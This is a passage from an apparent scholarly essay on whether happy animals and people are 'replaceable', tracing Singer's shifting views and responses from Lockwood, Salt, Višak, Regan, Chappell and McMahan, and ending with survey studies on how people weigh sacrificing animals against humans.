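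Singer thought this picture could explain why people are not replaceable once their journey has begun, and why it is wrong to create a wretched being, whose journey is bound to end in frustration. He thought it could also explain why Parfit's two women act equally wrongly, since each needlessly sends out a traveller with worse prospects than one she could have sent instead. He cautioned that it was only a metaphor, and wrote that fully satisfactory answers in this area had yet to be found.

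The picture of life as a journey fits most people's sense that the death of a young adult is worse than that of a newborn or a very old person. But it doesn't match Singer's stated reason for protecting persons, which is their desire to go on living. A contented man who lives from day to day may have few goals and little invested in them, yet want to live as much as anyone does. He has full protection if his desire to live is what matters, but much less if what matters is how far he has travelled towards a destination.

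The journey comparison also does not explain why two completed journeys could not make up for one that is cut short. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had raised a version of this question about the first edition, and Singer answered with the debit view, which holds that creating a desire opens a debt that satisfying it only cancels. When Leslie Francis raised the question again in the 2011 discussion, Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He said he had meant only that a new life as good as the old one does not balance the loss. If so, the farmer cannot justify killing a self-conscious animal by replacing it with a similar one. But Singer admitted that his view does not rule out killing a being in order to replace it with one whose life will be much better.

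### Puppies for the holidays

The philosopher Michael Lockwood tested Singer's other claim, that merely conscious beings are replaceable. His paper, *Singer on Killing and the Preference for Life* (1979), appeared directly after Singer's paper in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry*.

Lockwood observed that families with young children enjoy having a puppy but find a grown dog less appealing, and that any dog is a nuisance when they want to go on holiday. He imagined families having their dogs painlessly killed at the start of each holiday and getting new ones when they return. In his example, a company called Disposapup Ltd rears and house-trains the puppies, collects and kills them, and delivers the replacements. Each puppy has a short but very happy life, which it would not have had without the scheme. Lockwood concluded that Singer could find nothing directly wrong with it.

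Lockwood's case is effective because the families kill for so slight a reason as avoiding a kennel bill. Readers who accept the slaughter of contented hens may be influenced by the thought that people need to eat and farmers need to earn a living, but the replaceability argument does not depend on such needs. If a new animal fully makes up for the old one, there is no loss to justify, and saving that money is reason enough.

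In the 2011 discussion, Singer stressed that he was not claiming that dogs have no desires about the future. If they do have such desires, killing them thwarts those desires, and Disposapup wrongs its dogs even on Singer's theory. But the problem remains, because the company could switch to another affectionate animal that is merely conscious, and Singer would have to say that replacing it causes no loss.

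He might well be willing to say so. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he was "no great fan" of basing moral theories on commonly accepted intuitions. Part of the discomfort also probably has other sources. People find it hard to believe that an animal that greets them at the door has no sense of yesterday or tomorrow, and they may suspect that a family that disposes of its pets so easily will be callous in other ways. The rest of the discomfort seems to reflect a judgment that the family owed something to this particular puppy, an obligation that Singer's account of merely conscious beings does not allow for.

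### The mixed theory of 2011

In the preface to the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) wrote that whether a new being can compensate for the death of a similar one was among the questions that left him in "the greatest philosophical uncertainty". He no longer had any confidence that preference utilitarianism alone gave a satisfactory answer, and he called this the most significant philosophical change in the edition.

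One reason was that preference utilitarianism gives so little value to creating happy lives. Singer asked readers to imagine a Happy Sheep Universe, in which the only sentient beings are sheep that have plenty of grass and die quickly and without suffering once their offspring are mature. It seemed obvious to him that this universe is better than one with no sentient life, and he thought the same of a universe full of people with rich lives. But creating either universe satisfies no existing desire, so a theory that counts only desires cannot easily explain why they are better.

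Each generation of sheep replaces the last, although nobody kills them. Anyone who thinks this universe is better than an empty one must count the pleasure of beings who might never have existed. Singer did so by adding preference-independent value to his theory, which is value that something has whether or not anyone wants it. He left open whether only pleasure has this value or whether love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty have it too.

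In principle, the mixed theory supports Singer's view that a hen is replaceable and a person is not. A hen's death loses only preference-independent value, which a new hen can restore, while a person's death also thwarts a desire to live, which no new being can satisfy. But persons' lives also contain a great deal of preference-independent value, so there is now some reason to create new people. Whether persons are irreplaceable therefore depends on how much of that value it takes to outweigh one person's desire to live. Singer acknowledged that it isn't easy to see how to proceed when the two kinds of value conflict, and McMahan argues that enough new happy lives would outweigh the desire.

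Singer has since conceded much of this criticism. In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) calls the combination awkward and offers the excuse that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time the manuscript was due. He adds that McMahan's essay ably shows the difficulties the combination causes him.

### Why hedonism removes the boundary

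Singer became a hedonistic utilitarian while writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. The book reconsiders the ethics of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. In the foreword, Singer connects this change with his new acceptance that ethics is objective.

Before that, he had followed Hare in treating moral judgments as prescriptions that a person must be willing to apply to everyone. Someone who tests a prescription by imagining being in each affected person's position, with that person's desires, is naturally led to preference utilitarianism. Once Singer came to believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, he no longer had to start from desires. Replaceability was therefore not his only reason for changing his view, and the change meant giving up what he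 had long considered one of the main advantages of his earlier theory.

Preference utilitarianism had the advantage that it could object to killing people who want to live. Allegri illustrates this with a person who has no prospect of a happy future but still doesn't want to die. Somebody kills this person painlessly and in complete secrecy, and no friends or relatives are left to grieve. A preference utilitarian can object that the person wanted to live, but a hedonistic utilitarian can't, because on that theory a desire matters only through its effects on how people feel, and the victim never feels frustrated.

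If the victim would have had a happy future, the hedonist can object to the loss of that happiness. But on the total view, a successor's happiness can make up for the loss, just as it can when a hen is killed. The person's awareness of having a future no longer makes them irreplaceable.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the premise behind this conclusion. They write that for a hedonist, the distinction between beings with self-awareness and beings without it is "not intrinsically significant". They suggest that self-aware beings may be capable of greater pleasure, but presumably also of greater misery. They say that a hedonist can appeal to indirect reasons to explain why killing humans is generally worse than killing animals. A human death is likely to cause more unhappiness among those close to the victim, and more anxiety among others who fear being killed.

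These reasons are strong in ordinary life, where most people have friends and most murders become known. They are weaker in the cases where the replaceability argument is most disturbing. They do not apply to the secret killing of an isolated person, or to Jamieson's case, in which everybody dies painlessly at once and nobody is left to grieve or be afraid.

McMahan nevertheless argues that Singer's change of theory does not affect what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons. McMahan rejects the debit view, so he thinks Singer's earlier theory already implied that persons are replaceable. He also points out that hedonism alone does not imply this, because a hedonist can take the prior existence view. On his account, a utilitarian's answer depends on whose welfare counts, not on whether welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied desires.

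He is right about the role of the prior existence view, but neither form of hedonism supports the boundary Singer wanted between replaceable hens and irreplaceable persons. Both are replaceable on the total view, and neither is on the prior existence view. Singer could restore the boundary by returning to his 1979 compromise, but he would need a reason to count future hens and future persons by different rules. It is hard to see what that reason could be if self-awareness has no significance in itself.

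Some philosophers still defend the boundary on Singer's earlier terms, as Shelly Kagan did in *The Ethics of Killing Animals* (2015), a collection edited by Tatjana Višak and Robert Garner. Sebo reports in a review of the collection that Kagan finds the total view more plausible than its rivals, all things considered, and accepts that animals without interests in their future therefore seem to be replaceable. Kagan also argues that preference utilitarians can accept this without accepting that persons are replaceable. Singer could not use this defence himself because he was no longer a preference utilitarian when the collection appeared.

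He also remained unsure about the total view. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer recalled once calling it nonsense to suppose that anyone could benefit a non-existent being by creating it, and said he was now less sure. He was still unsure whether it is good to bring happy beings into existence, and whether doing so can justify killing them. In the 2025 foreword, he declined to answer McMahan and his other critics in detail, and invited younger philosophers who sympathize with his work to do so.

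## The view that no sentient being is replaceable

In 2023, Singer hesitated over a claim he had once accepted, as Henry Salt did, that nobody can benefit a being by creating it. If Salt was right, a farmer who kills one hen and hatches another harms the first without benefiting the second. The same would hold for killing and replacing people. Someone who accepts Salt's claim therefore has little reason to distinguish replaceable hens from irreplaceable persons, although the claim alone does not show that no sentient being is replaceable.

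### Salt and the logic of the larder

In his first reply to Stephen, *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist* (June 1896), Salt attacked the idea that people who breed a pig for food earn gratitude that outweighs what they later do to it. He wrote that a father could claim the right to kill and eat his children on the same grounds. He thought the argument would justify slavery and cannibalism equally well.

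Stephen was not the first to use this argument. In a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that members had to consider a blue rock in existence, not one before existence. Salt repeated this exchange for decades, including in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (Salt, 1923), where he was answering Dean Inge, a churchman who had borrowed Stephen's line about the pig. Salt wrote that Forster's few words contained the essence of the matter.

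Forster's distinction is a problem for Stephen's talk of a bargain. The pig in *The Philosopher and the Pig* protests that it did not "purchase life on condition of my own butchery". Parties to a bargain can accept or refuse its terms, but when a farmer decides to breed a pig, the pig does not yet exist to do either. Salt (1914), in *The Humanities of Diet*, called the bargain argument "the logic of the larder" and mocked it as an imaginary choice made in an imaginary condition before birth.

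Salt's best-known statement of the objection is in the same book, in the essay "Logic of the Larder", which Delon quotes at length. Salt argued that people need "the terra firma of existence" under them before they can be glad that they were born. Anyone who argues "as if from the abyss of the non-existent" is calling something good or bad, happy or unhappy, when there is nothing to describe. Salt later wrote, in 1923, that even if animals do exist in some form before birth, we would have no reason to assume that they were less happy then, so the breeder still could not claim to have benefited them.

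The first of Salt's two objections is that the argument excuses far too much, including breeding human beings for use. A meat eater might answer that children, unlike pigs, grow into persons. Singer devised a case that removes this difference. Suppose parents can have a clone made of each newborn child, to supply organs when the child is older. Scientists alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until they are painlessly killed for their organs. They are kept apart from other people so that nobody grows too fond of them. Payments for the organs pay for rearing the next generation of clones. If only Buddhists refused to take part, a modern Stephen could tell them that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone, because if everyone were Buddhist, there would be no clones.

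Singer doesn't see how anyone can use the replaceability argument to defend eating meat and still condemn this organ bank, except by favouring humans simply for being human. That is awkward for most meat eaters. But, as he admits, it doesn't refute the argument itself, because a determined defender of the total view can accept both the farm and the organ bank.

Salt's second objection, that the animal gains nothing by being born, is the one that modern philosophers have developed.

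### Death as a loss and creation as no gain

The German philosopher Tatjana Višak defends the objection within utilitarianism. *Killing Happy Animals* (Višak 2013) examines arguments for "animal-friendly" farming, including the claim that people who eat animals give them a pleasant life, which seems better than not existing at all. Višak contends that anyone who accepts these arguments must, to be coherent, also accept other positions that most people would reject. Višak recommends that utilitarians instead adopt the prior existence view, on which death harms the animal that dies and creation benefits no one.

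If harming someone means making her life go worse than it would otherwise have gone, killing a hen differs from never creating one, even though neither a dead hen nor a hen that never hatched has any welfare. When the farmer kills a two-year-old hen, her whole life contains two units of welfare. It would have contained ten if he had spared her, so she loses eight. The hen who takes her place will also have eight units, but she would never have existed if the farmer had spared the first hen. She would then have had no level of welfare at all, not even zero, to compare with the eight units she gets.

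Salt found the same distinction in the Roman poet Lucretius, whom he quoted against Dean Inge. Lucretius asks "what harm not to have been born?" and grants in the same lines that whoever has been born must want to go on living as long as pleasure lasts.

On Višak's theory, death can be a loss to a hen even if she does not think about her future or know that she has one. A hedonist can therefore hold it, and so can someone unconvinced that farm animals are self-conscious. However, the theory does not give the graded protection Singer wanted, except insofar as some animals have more welfare to lose than others. Delon observes that most writers on the subject either accept replaceability for both persons and other animals or, like Višak, deny it for both.

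McMahan thinks the prior existence view may be the only form of utilitarianism that avoids making persons replaceable. He dislikes the name, though, because it wrongly suggests that the theory ignores everyone who does not exist yet.

### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Hare thought a short happy life was better for a trout than no life. According to one argument, this is impossible. If existing were better for the trout than never existing, then it would have been worse for the trout never to have existed. But if it had never existed, there would have been no trout for anything to be worse for.

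The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson accepts the consequence that this argument treats as absurd. According to Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, he claims that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that non-existence is worse for them than a good life would have been. They object that his argument for this is invalid and has false premises, and that the premises remain highly problematic even after they repair the reasoning. His conclusion is also hard to take seriously. It implies that a couple who stop at two children leave countless possible third children worse off. The couple could do little about this, since whichever child they had next, the others would still never exist.

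A better way to defend Hare doesn't rely on possible people. Someone whose life has been nothing but pain might say it would have been better for her if she had never been born. She seems to be making sense, and she already has what Salt calls the terra firma of existence to argue from. If her comparison makes sense, so does the opposite comparison by someone whose life has gone well, such as a woman who is glad that her parents met. On this account, existing can be better for a person as long as she exists in one of the two outcomes. It doesn't follow that never existing would have been worse for her, because she wouldn't have been there for it to be worse for.

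This position seems coherent, and Salt goes too far in calling it nonsense. But it does not fully support Stephen's argument. If only those who already exist can make the comparison, a farmer who decides not to breed a pig has made no pig worse off. If pigs can be glad to have been born, that gladness is a reason for a pig to be content with its birth, but it is not obviously a reason for anyone to have bred the pig.

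Delon describes an intermediate position in which existence is an absolute benefit but not a comparative one. A happy life is good for the pig that lives it, but it is not better for the pig than never existing. Delon leaves open whether an absolute benefit to one animal can make up for an ordinary harm to another, such as death.

A total utilitarian can accept Salt's objection to the pig's supposed gain and still think the world might be better for containing more happy animals, even if it is better for none of them. To rule out replacement, Višak and other defenders of the prior existence view need the further principle that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. Many people find that principle attractive, since it is hard to see the point of improving the world if nobody is better off.

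Singer rejects it. He quotes Salt's advice never to argue from the abyss of the non-existent and asks, "But why not?" If we don't give up fossil fuels, the people for whose sake we ought to do so will never exist, yet he thinks how good their lives would be is plainly relevant to the choice. McMahan's same-number objection applies here too, so one can give up Višak's principle in the climate case without accepting the total view. But the principle has another difficulty that does not depend on how many people will exist.

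### The child who will only suffer

Singer describes a child with a genetic defect who will live in utter misery for a year or two and then die. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive this child knowingly. On the prior existence view, however, the child's suffering does not count in the decision, because the child will exist only if the parents choose to conceive. McMahan concludes that the view gives no moral reason, apart from effects on other people, against creating someone whose life would be wholly bad, and he regards this as one of the grounds for rejecting it.

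The same gap appears in farming. On the prior existence view, a farmer who makes a healthy bird miserable by caging it acts wrongly, because the bird already exists. But suppose a breeder produces birds whose genes guarantee them a life of pain, however they are treated. Delon notes that views of this kind provide no direct reason against breeding such animals. This is a problem for a theory on which it is wrong to kill a contented hen painlessly.

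The obvious repair is to count a miserable being's suffering as a reason not to create it, but Singer replies that happiness must then count too. In a passage McMahan quotes, he writes that if we do something bad by creating a miserable being, "it is difficult to explain why we do not do something good" by creating a happy one. And if creating a happy hen is good, the farmer can weigh that good against the killing. Delon reports that in 2006 Singer and Jim Mason still called sound explanations of the difference "extraordinarily difficult to find."

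One possible explanation draws on *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to *The Spectator* in which Salt (1928) wrote that our duties to animals begin at their birth and last until their death. Someone who agrees could say that the parents are wrong to put themselves in a position where, once the child is born, they will owe it relief from pain that they already know they can't provide. This reply gets the right answer for a strange reason. Parents who do everything possible for the child after it is born have neglected no duty, and if a doctor can end its life quickly, the theory's only objection to conceiving it is the distress to everyone else and the short time it suffers. The child's pain ought to matter before conception, when the parents could still prevent it.

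Singer's debit view offers a different explanation. It treats each desire as a debit, which satisfying the desire merely cancels. A miserable child's desires cannot be satisfied, so the debits remain, while a happy child's desires are satisfied and leave a balance of zero. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so, as Singer saw, the view implies that even the best lives have a slightly negative balance.

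Delon points to a third possibility, the "wide person-affecting" views discussed in Višak's book. On a wide view, the fact that a life would be bad for the person living it is a reason not to create her, even though never existing would not have been better for her. Conceiving the miserable child is therefore wrong because of the child's own suffering. But the same reasoning applies equally to good lives. McMahan thinks the wide account explains better than Singer's impersonal one why we have some reason to create well-off individuals. He considers that reason comparatively weak, but weak reasons can add up, and enough happy hens might then outweigh the death of one. A wide view rules out replacing any hen only if it applies to bad lives and not to good ones, and its defenders would then have to explain the difference, as Singer demands.

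Perhaps the most promising answer appeals to complaints. If the parents conceive the miserable child, that child will have a complaint against them, but if a different couple decide not to conceive a happy child, nobody will have a complaint. The difference is whether acting wrongly leaves a victim, not whether pain matters more than pleasure. Nor does the answer need to appeal to merely possible children, because the sufferer will be real if the parents go ahead. Bykvist and Campbell likewise argue that we can make sense of our obligations about procreation without giving merely possible beings moral standing, although they assume that creating an ecstatic person makes the world better, which this answer does not need.

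The answer needs some refinement, since every life includes some suffering. Imagine a hen who will have nine units of pleasure and one unit of pain. If her pain counted against hatching her and her pleasure counted for nothing, it would be wrong to hatch her, and wrong to have almost any child. Her pleasure must therefore be able to offset her own pain, but not a loss to another hen. On this version, a being's happiness can make it permissible to create her but gives no positive reason to do so, and the farmer cannot use the remaining eight units to justify killing the hen she replaces.

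That is exactly the rule a defender of irreplaceability wants, and it fits fairly well with the common opinion that parents may have a happy child but don't have to. It is harder to say whether the rule explains that opinion or merely restates it. A critic will ask why happiness that is good enough to cancel pain should lose all its force when there is no more pain to cancel. The rule also does not remove every difficulty about choosing who will exist, since it leaves the second of Parfit's two women without a victim because her child's life is worth living.

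Another objection to this view is that if happiness never gives a reason to create anyone, Singer's universe of people with rich lives seems no better than an empty one. Singer finds that plainly wrong, but he concedes that he has no argument to persuade someone who accepts it, and that such a person could attribute our reluctance to an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our young. This is probably a basic disagreement. People who think the empty universe would be a loss will be drawn to the total view, while those who don't can reasonably deny that a farmer makes up for killing a hen by creating another happy one.

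### Miguel's restriction on consequences

Miguel reaches a similar conclusion about farm animals without denying that new happiness counts. He lets utilitarians keep hedonism, maximization and the total view, and restricts only what counts as a consequence. Under this restriction, the next hen's welfare results from the whole sequence of killing and restocking rather than the killing alone, so it cannot help justify the killing.

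Miguel supports the restriction with a case of sabotage in which you save someone's life and a stranger kills a third person because you succeeded. If that death is a consequence of your rescue, the rescue may have been wrong merely because someone else chose to respond to it with murder. Miguel finds this intolerable, and he is surely right that the murder is the stranger's doing. Persson had made a related suggestion in 2017, that raising good lives cannot compensate for killing because a single act can end a good life but cannot raise one.

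A farmer might try to get round the restriction with a machine that kills a hen and rears another at the press of one button. Miguel replies that someone had to set up the machine, so the new life still results from a sequence of acts, which is a fair answer to a farmer who built the machine himself.

In a harder case, the death itself frees the resources the successor needs. Suppose a pond has only enough oxygen for ten trout, and a fertilized egg will develop only if one of the ten dies. Someone painlessly kills a trout. The oxygen level rises, the egg hatches, and the young fish has as much welfare as the dead one would have had. Nobody breeds it, feeds it or does anything else to help it live.

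Miguel's own examples suggest that the new trout's welfare counts here. He writes that somebody's decision to benefit a person if you push her in the street does not make the push permissible. The push would be permissible if it made a bullet miss her, because then the good result would come from your act alone. The killing likewise leads to the hatching through rising oxygen, without anyone's further decision. A total utilitarian who accepts the restriction therefore has to count the new trout's welfare and conclude that the killing involves no loss.

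In a variant of this case, the egg is in a bucket beside the pond, and the person who kills the trout must then tip the egg into the water. The new life now results from two acts, and the restriction forbids counting it in favour of the first. It is hard to believe that the trout's claim to its life depends on whether its killer needs a second act to create the new one.

Miguel counts the woman's escape as the result of the push, even though somebody presumably fired the bullet. That makes it hard for him to object here, as he does about the machine, that somebody must have stocked the pond. If every earlier human act turned what followed into the result of a sequence, hardly anything would be the consequence of a single act. Even the trout's death might not be, since the trout was there to be killed only because somebody had stocked the pond.

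The restriction also has implications outside animal ethics that many utilitarians would find harder to accept than the replaceability of hens. Miguel discusses Jones, whose lie deceives a would-be murderer. Miguel denies that "Jones saves a life" correctly describes what Jones did, because whether the victim lives also depends on what the murderer does next. If the victim's survival is not a consequence of the lie, a utilitarian cannot cite it to defend the lie, even though it was Jones's only reason for lying.

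Višak's theory applies to the pond example without difficulty. The second trout will exist only if the first one dies, so its welfare cannot justify the killing, whether the egg was on the bottom of the pond or in the bucket.

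## The view that persons have a claim no replacement can cancel

Višak gives a successor's welfare no weight in the decision to kill. Other philosophers give it some weight but deny that it makes up for the killing. They think an individual who already exists has a claim to be spared, which a benefit to somebody else does not cancel. They disagree about which animals have this claim and whether anything can outweigh it.

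### Regan and the cup

Tom Regan gave the most uncompromising version in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Utilitarians, he argued, treat an individual like a cup that holds sweet and bitter liquids, and their basic mistake is to value only the liquids. In his view, certain individuals have equal *inherent value*, regardless of how pleasant their lives are or how useful they are to others.

Regan held that individuals with inherent value are owed respect, and that nobody may harm them merely to get the best overall result. In a later essay, he imagined killing his rich, cranky Aunt Bea, who would rather go on living, and giving a large part of her money to a children's hospital. He thought this would be wrong even if it did more good than anything else he could do. His objection would be the same if the money instead paid for fertility treatment that led to the birth of a happy child,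 and he wouldn't need to deny that the child's life was good.

Regan attributed inherent value to any *subject of a life*, a being with beliefs, desires, perception, memory, feelings and a sense of its own future. Such a being can act in pursuit of its goals, and its life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its usefulness to others. Regan considered meeting this description sufficient for inherent value but did not claim that it was necessary. He argued that mentally normal mammals aged one year or more clearly meet the description. He chose them as safe cases rather than as a boundary, and he urged people to give younger mammals and human infants the benefit of the doubt. In later work he included birds.

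Regan's list includes a sense of the future, so it is closer to Singer's account of a person than to mere sentience. His view protects many more animals than Singer's, mainly because he thought ordinary mammals have this sense. So Stephen's pig probably qualifies, although farmers usually slaughter pigs well before their first birthday.

Equal inherent value does not make every death equally bad. Regan discussed an overloaded lifeboat carrying four people and a dog, all of whom will drown unless one goes overboard. He said it should be the dog, because a dog loses less by dying than a human does, and that this would hold even if the choice were between a million dogs and the four people. He denied that many smaller losses could add up to outweigh a greater one. But everyone in the lifeboat faces death, while a successor who has not been conceived faces no loss, so the case does not justify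 replacing Aunt Bea.

Delon observes that replaceability is a crucial ground for rights-based objections to utilitarianism. Regan's theory avoids replaceability but is less plausible in borderline cases, because memory and a sense of the future come in degrees, while inherent value does not. Under the theory, an animal with barely enough of these capacities has the same standing as an adult human, and one with slightly less has no assured standing.

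### Regretting a loss and judging it outweighed

Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian, takes seriously the complaint that utilitarians treat people as receptacles, but thinks they can answer it. *Value Receptacles* (2015) argues that they should begin by saying that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. Suppose a utilitarian became convinced that some pain of Bob's was good in itself for him. Someone who cares about Bob would then see no reason in the pain itself to relieve it. Someone who only wants the universe to contain less pain would relieve it anyway, and that person really does treat Bob as a receptacle.

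Caring about people's interests is not enough, however, because one might still care only about their sum. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for one of two poisoned people. Saving either would do equal good, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks this is a deep moral mistake and that she should be torn, because she has a separate, equally strong reason to save each person.

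He calls his alternative *token-pluralistic utilitarianism*. On this view, each person's welfare is a separate good, rather than a contribution to a single good, total welfare, and a decent person wants Bob's welfare and Sally's welfare each for its own sake.

On this view, we can regret a loss while judging that something else outweighs it. If you invest $5 and get $10 back, you have nothing to regret, since all you wanted from the $5 was wealth, and you now have more. If a doctor gives the only dose of a drug to the patient who will benefit most, and another patient dies, she has done the right thing but still has reason to regret his death for his sake, because the first patient's recovery does nothing for him. His loss is outweighed in the sense that she should still have given the dose to the first patient, but it is regrettable because something of value has gone which the gain does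 not contain.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that Chappell was attacking a straw man. In a passage that Chappell (2018) quotes in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Lazar argued that total welfare is just everyone's individual welfare taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake without valuing the parts. But *Value Receptacles* gives an example of someone doing this. A person offered an equally pleasant massage of either foot is usually indifferent between them, because he wants the pleasure and does not care which foot it comes from. Connie mistakenly thinks of people in the same way, caring about welfare but not about whose it is.

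Chappell's account changes how a farmer should feel about replacing a hen more than what the farmer should do. If the new hen gains as much welfare as the old one loses, total welfare is unchanged. The farmer may still kill the old hen, but ought to feel torn and regret her death.

Chappell makes more progress with persons by adding a second reason that death is bad. Besides preventing future happiness, he suggests, death thwarts important plans and projects, and this harm could outweigh the slight gain from replacing the victim with a marginally happier person. It gives no extra protection to a contented hen that has no projects. The woman of 40 has 40 good years left, and the child who will exist if she dies will live for 80. On Chappell's theory, killing her makes things worse only if thwarting her projects is a harm of more than 40 units. He concedes that this leaves open replacing people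 with others who would be happier by a large enough margin.

Chappell also recognizes an asymmetry between the woman and the child. If somebody kills her, we can regret it for her sake, but if nobody does, the child never exists, so our concern for that life must be in some sense impersonal. He doesn't conclude that the child's welfare should count for less, though he says utilitarians could adopt that rule on other grounds. Without it, his theory gives each person a claim that remains even when it is overridden, but the claim doesn't protect them from being killed in those cases.

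### How McMahan measures an interest in living

McMahan starts from the view that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be when it comes and how closely the individual is connected psychologically to its later self. Lasting memories, intentions and character traits provide such connections. A 20-year-old medical student has many connections to herself at 50. A conscious fetus has only one, the continuation of the same mind, and a newborn has slightly more. Death may deprive the newborn of more good years than it would the student, but the newborn has a much weaker interest in having them.

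For a benefit of the same size, McMahan considers the reason to create a new life weaker than this interest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the reason to create each good year in a new life has a strength of 1, the reason to preserve a year for a newborn has a strength of 1.1, and the reason to preserve one for an adult has a strength of 10. If a newborn has a condition that will allow it only 20 good years, the reason not to kill it has a strength of 22. The reason to create a different child who would live for 80 good years has a strength of 80, so it outweighs the reason not to kill the newborn if the two children cannot both live. The reason not to kill the woman of 40 has a strength of 400, which far outweighs the reason to create the same new child.

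McMahan bases this verdict on newborns on a more familiar judgment. Many people believe that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of poor quality, the pregnant woman has a moral reason to have an abortion and conceive another child. McMahan argues that anyone who accepts this about a fetus late in pregnancy should also accept it about a premature infant who is less developed than that fetus. People vilified Singer for saying that infants are replaceable, and McMahan defends a more moderate version of the claim. He gives more weight than Singer does to the reason not to kill an infant, and he mainly has in mind infants whose lives would be unusually short or bad.

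He also uses "replaceable" more loosely than Singer did. On the figures above, a newborn with 20 good years ahead is not fully replaced by another child with 20, since 20 is less than 22, so the successor has to be better off. The same applies to animals with even a weak interest in living. In the shed of 100 hens, regular slaughter and restocking produced as much welfare as letting the first hens live. On McMahan's view it is still worse, because each slaughter also frustrates a small interest that the next hen's life does not satisfy. A slightly happier replacement flock could make up for this.

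### Why McMahan adds constraints

Enough new lives will outweigh the woman's interest, however strong it is. On the invented figures, six children who each live for 80 good years provide a reason of strength 480, against 400 for her interest. McMahan gives this problem of numbers as one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism. He therefore adds *constraints*, which are moral rules against doing something to someone even when it would produce a better outcome. They forbid harming or killing anyone who has not made himself liable to it, as an attacker might.

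The constraints against harming grow stronger with the victim's moral status, which McMahan bases on psychological capacities. The constraint is stronger against harming a person than against doing the same harm to an animal that is not self-conscious. There may be no constraint against killing a fetus, though there are constraints against injuring one in ways that would harm the person it becomes. Newborns and animals that are not self-conscious can therefore be replaceable, because their interests and moral status, though real, are slight.

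McMahan needs both an interest in living and a constraint against killing because, although the same capacities tend to strengthen both, the interest can be weak while the constraint is strong. For example, an illness might be about to destroy a woman's memories and character, after which she would live contentedly for decades as someone psychologically quite different. Her present interest in those decades would be weak, but she would still be a self-conscious and rational person now, so the constraint against killing her now would have its full strength.

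McMahan does not think any constraint is absolute. He allows that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, and considers it enough that it never is in practice. That might change if creating happy beings took very few resources. He also describes a utilitarian theory, close to his own, that Singer could have adopted. It counts satisfied desires as a positive good, but only for those who exist whatever we choose, and gives them priority over the impersonal value of new lives. Because it has no constraints, though, this theory would still permit killing an innocent person to make way for some large number of well-off animals.

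### What people say about sacrificing animals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered a simpler way to divide the protection, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It permits sacrificing animals whenever that does the most good but forbids treating people this way. Nozick did not fully endorse the idea, but later philosophers often assumed it describes what most people think.

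In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020), Caviola, Kahane and colleagues tested this assumption in ten studies with 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. In the first study, 905 people read about a virus that is about to kill 100 individuals, where the only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy ones, who will die. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version about humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The average was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. Asked how many lives would justify killing ten, 65% said no number of humans would be enough, while 25% said this about pigs.

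The ratings for animals are near the middle of the scale, and a participant who was simply utilitarian about animals would have no reason to choose the middle. Caviola and his colleagues conclude that people accept constraints on harming every kind of victim, and that these constraints weaken as people value the victim less. A study of 113 people supports this reading. It used some dilemmas in which killing would save more lives than it took and others in which it would take more than it saved, so that the researchers could separate reluctance to harm from the wish to save the greater number. Reluctance to harm was much weaker for pigs than for humans, while the wish to save more did not differ significantly.

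One study asked 557 participants to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether one individual or object can easily be replaced by another. The average was 1.75 for a human, 4.46 for a pig and 5.98 for a chair. Participants also mostly rejected the statement that one human is less valuable than two, with an average of 2.35, though total utilitarianism would generally support it.

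The effect also appeared when people didn't know the case was fictional. Caviola and colleagues told 200 people on the Oxford campus about a medical experiment that would cause temporary pain to 50 piglets or 50 human infants but help thousands of others of the same species. When the experiment involved infants, 38% wrote arguments for a group campaigning against it, compared with 19% when it involved pigs. Participants also gave the group an average of 52 pence from their £3 payment to stop the research on infants, and 21 pence to stop the research on pigs.

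This pattern closely resembles McMahan's theory, in which constraints strengthen as moral status rises. But the participants did not assign status on his grounds. They found it more acceptable to kill ten chimpanzees to save 100 (4.43) than to do the same with humans so cognitively impaired that the chimpanzees were more intelligent (3.47). They also found it more acceptable to sacrifice puppies (3.80) than patients in a permanent vegetative state who would never feel anything again (3.10), even though they were more averse to harming the puppies. In an experiment about invented extraterrestrials, greater intelligence made killing seem slightly worse, so mental capacities have some influence. Being human seems to have a separate influence, though neither McMahan nor Regan would accept it as a reason.

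There does not appear to be a direct independent replication of the ten studies, but related work supports their findings. Caviola (2022), in *Humans first*, reports six further studies with 2,217 participants, most of whom put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Children may be different. An earlier American study found them less inclined than adults to value humans above animals, and Paruzel-Czachura, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, tested whether this would hold in Poland with 412 people, including children aged six to nine. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, found that people judged torturing an animal worse than killing it, an attitude that defenders of humane slaughter rely on. The difference shrank or reversed when the victim was human.

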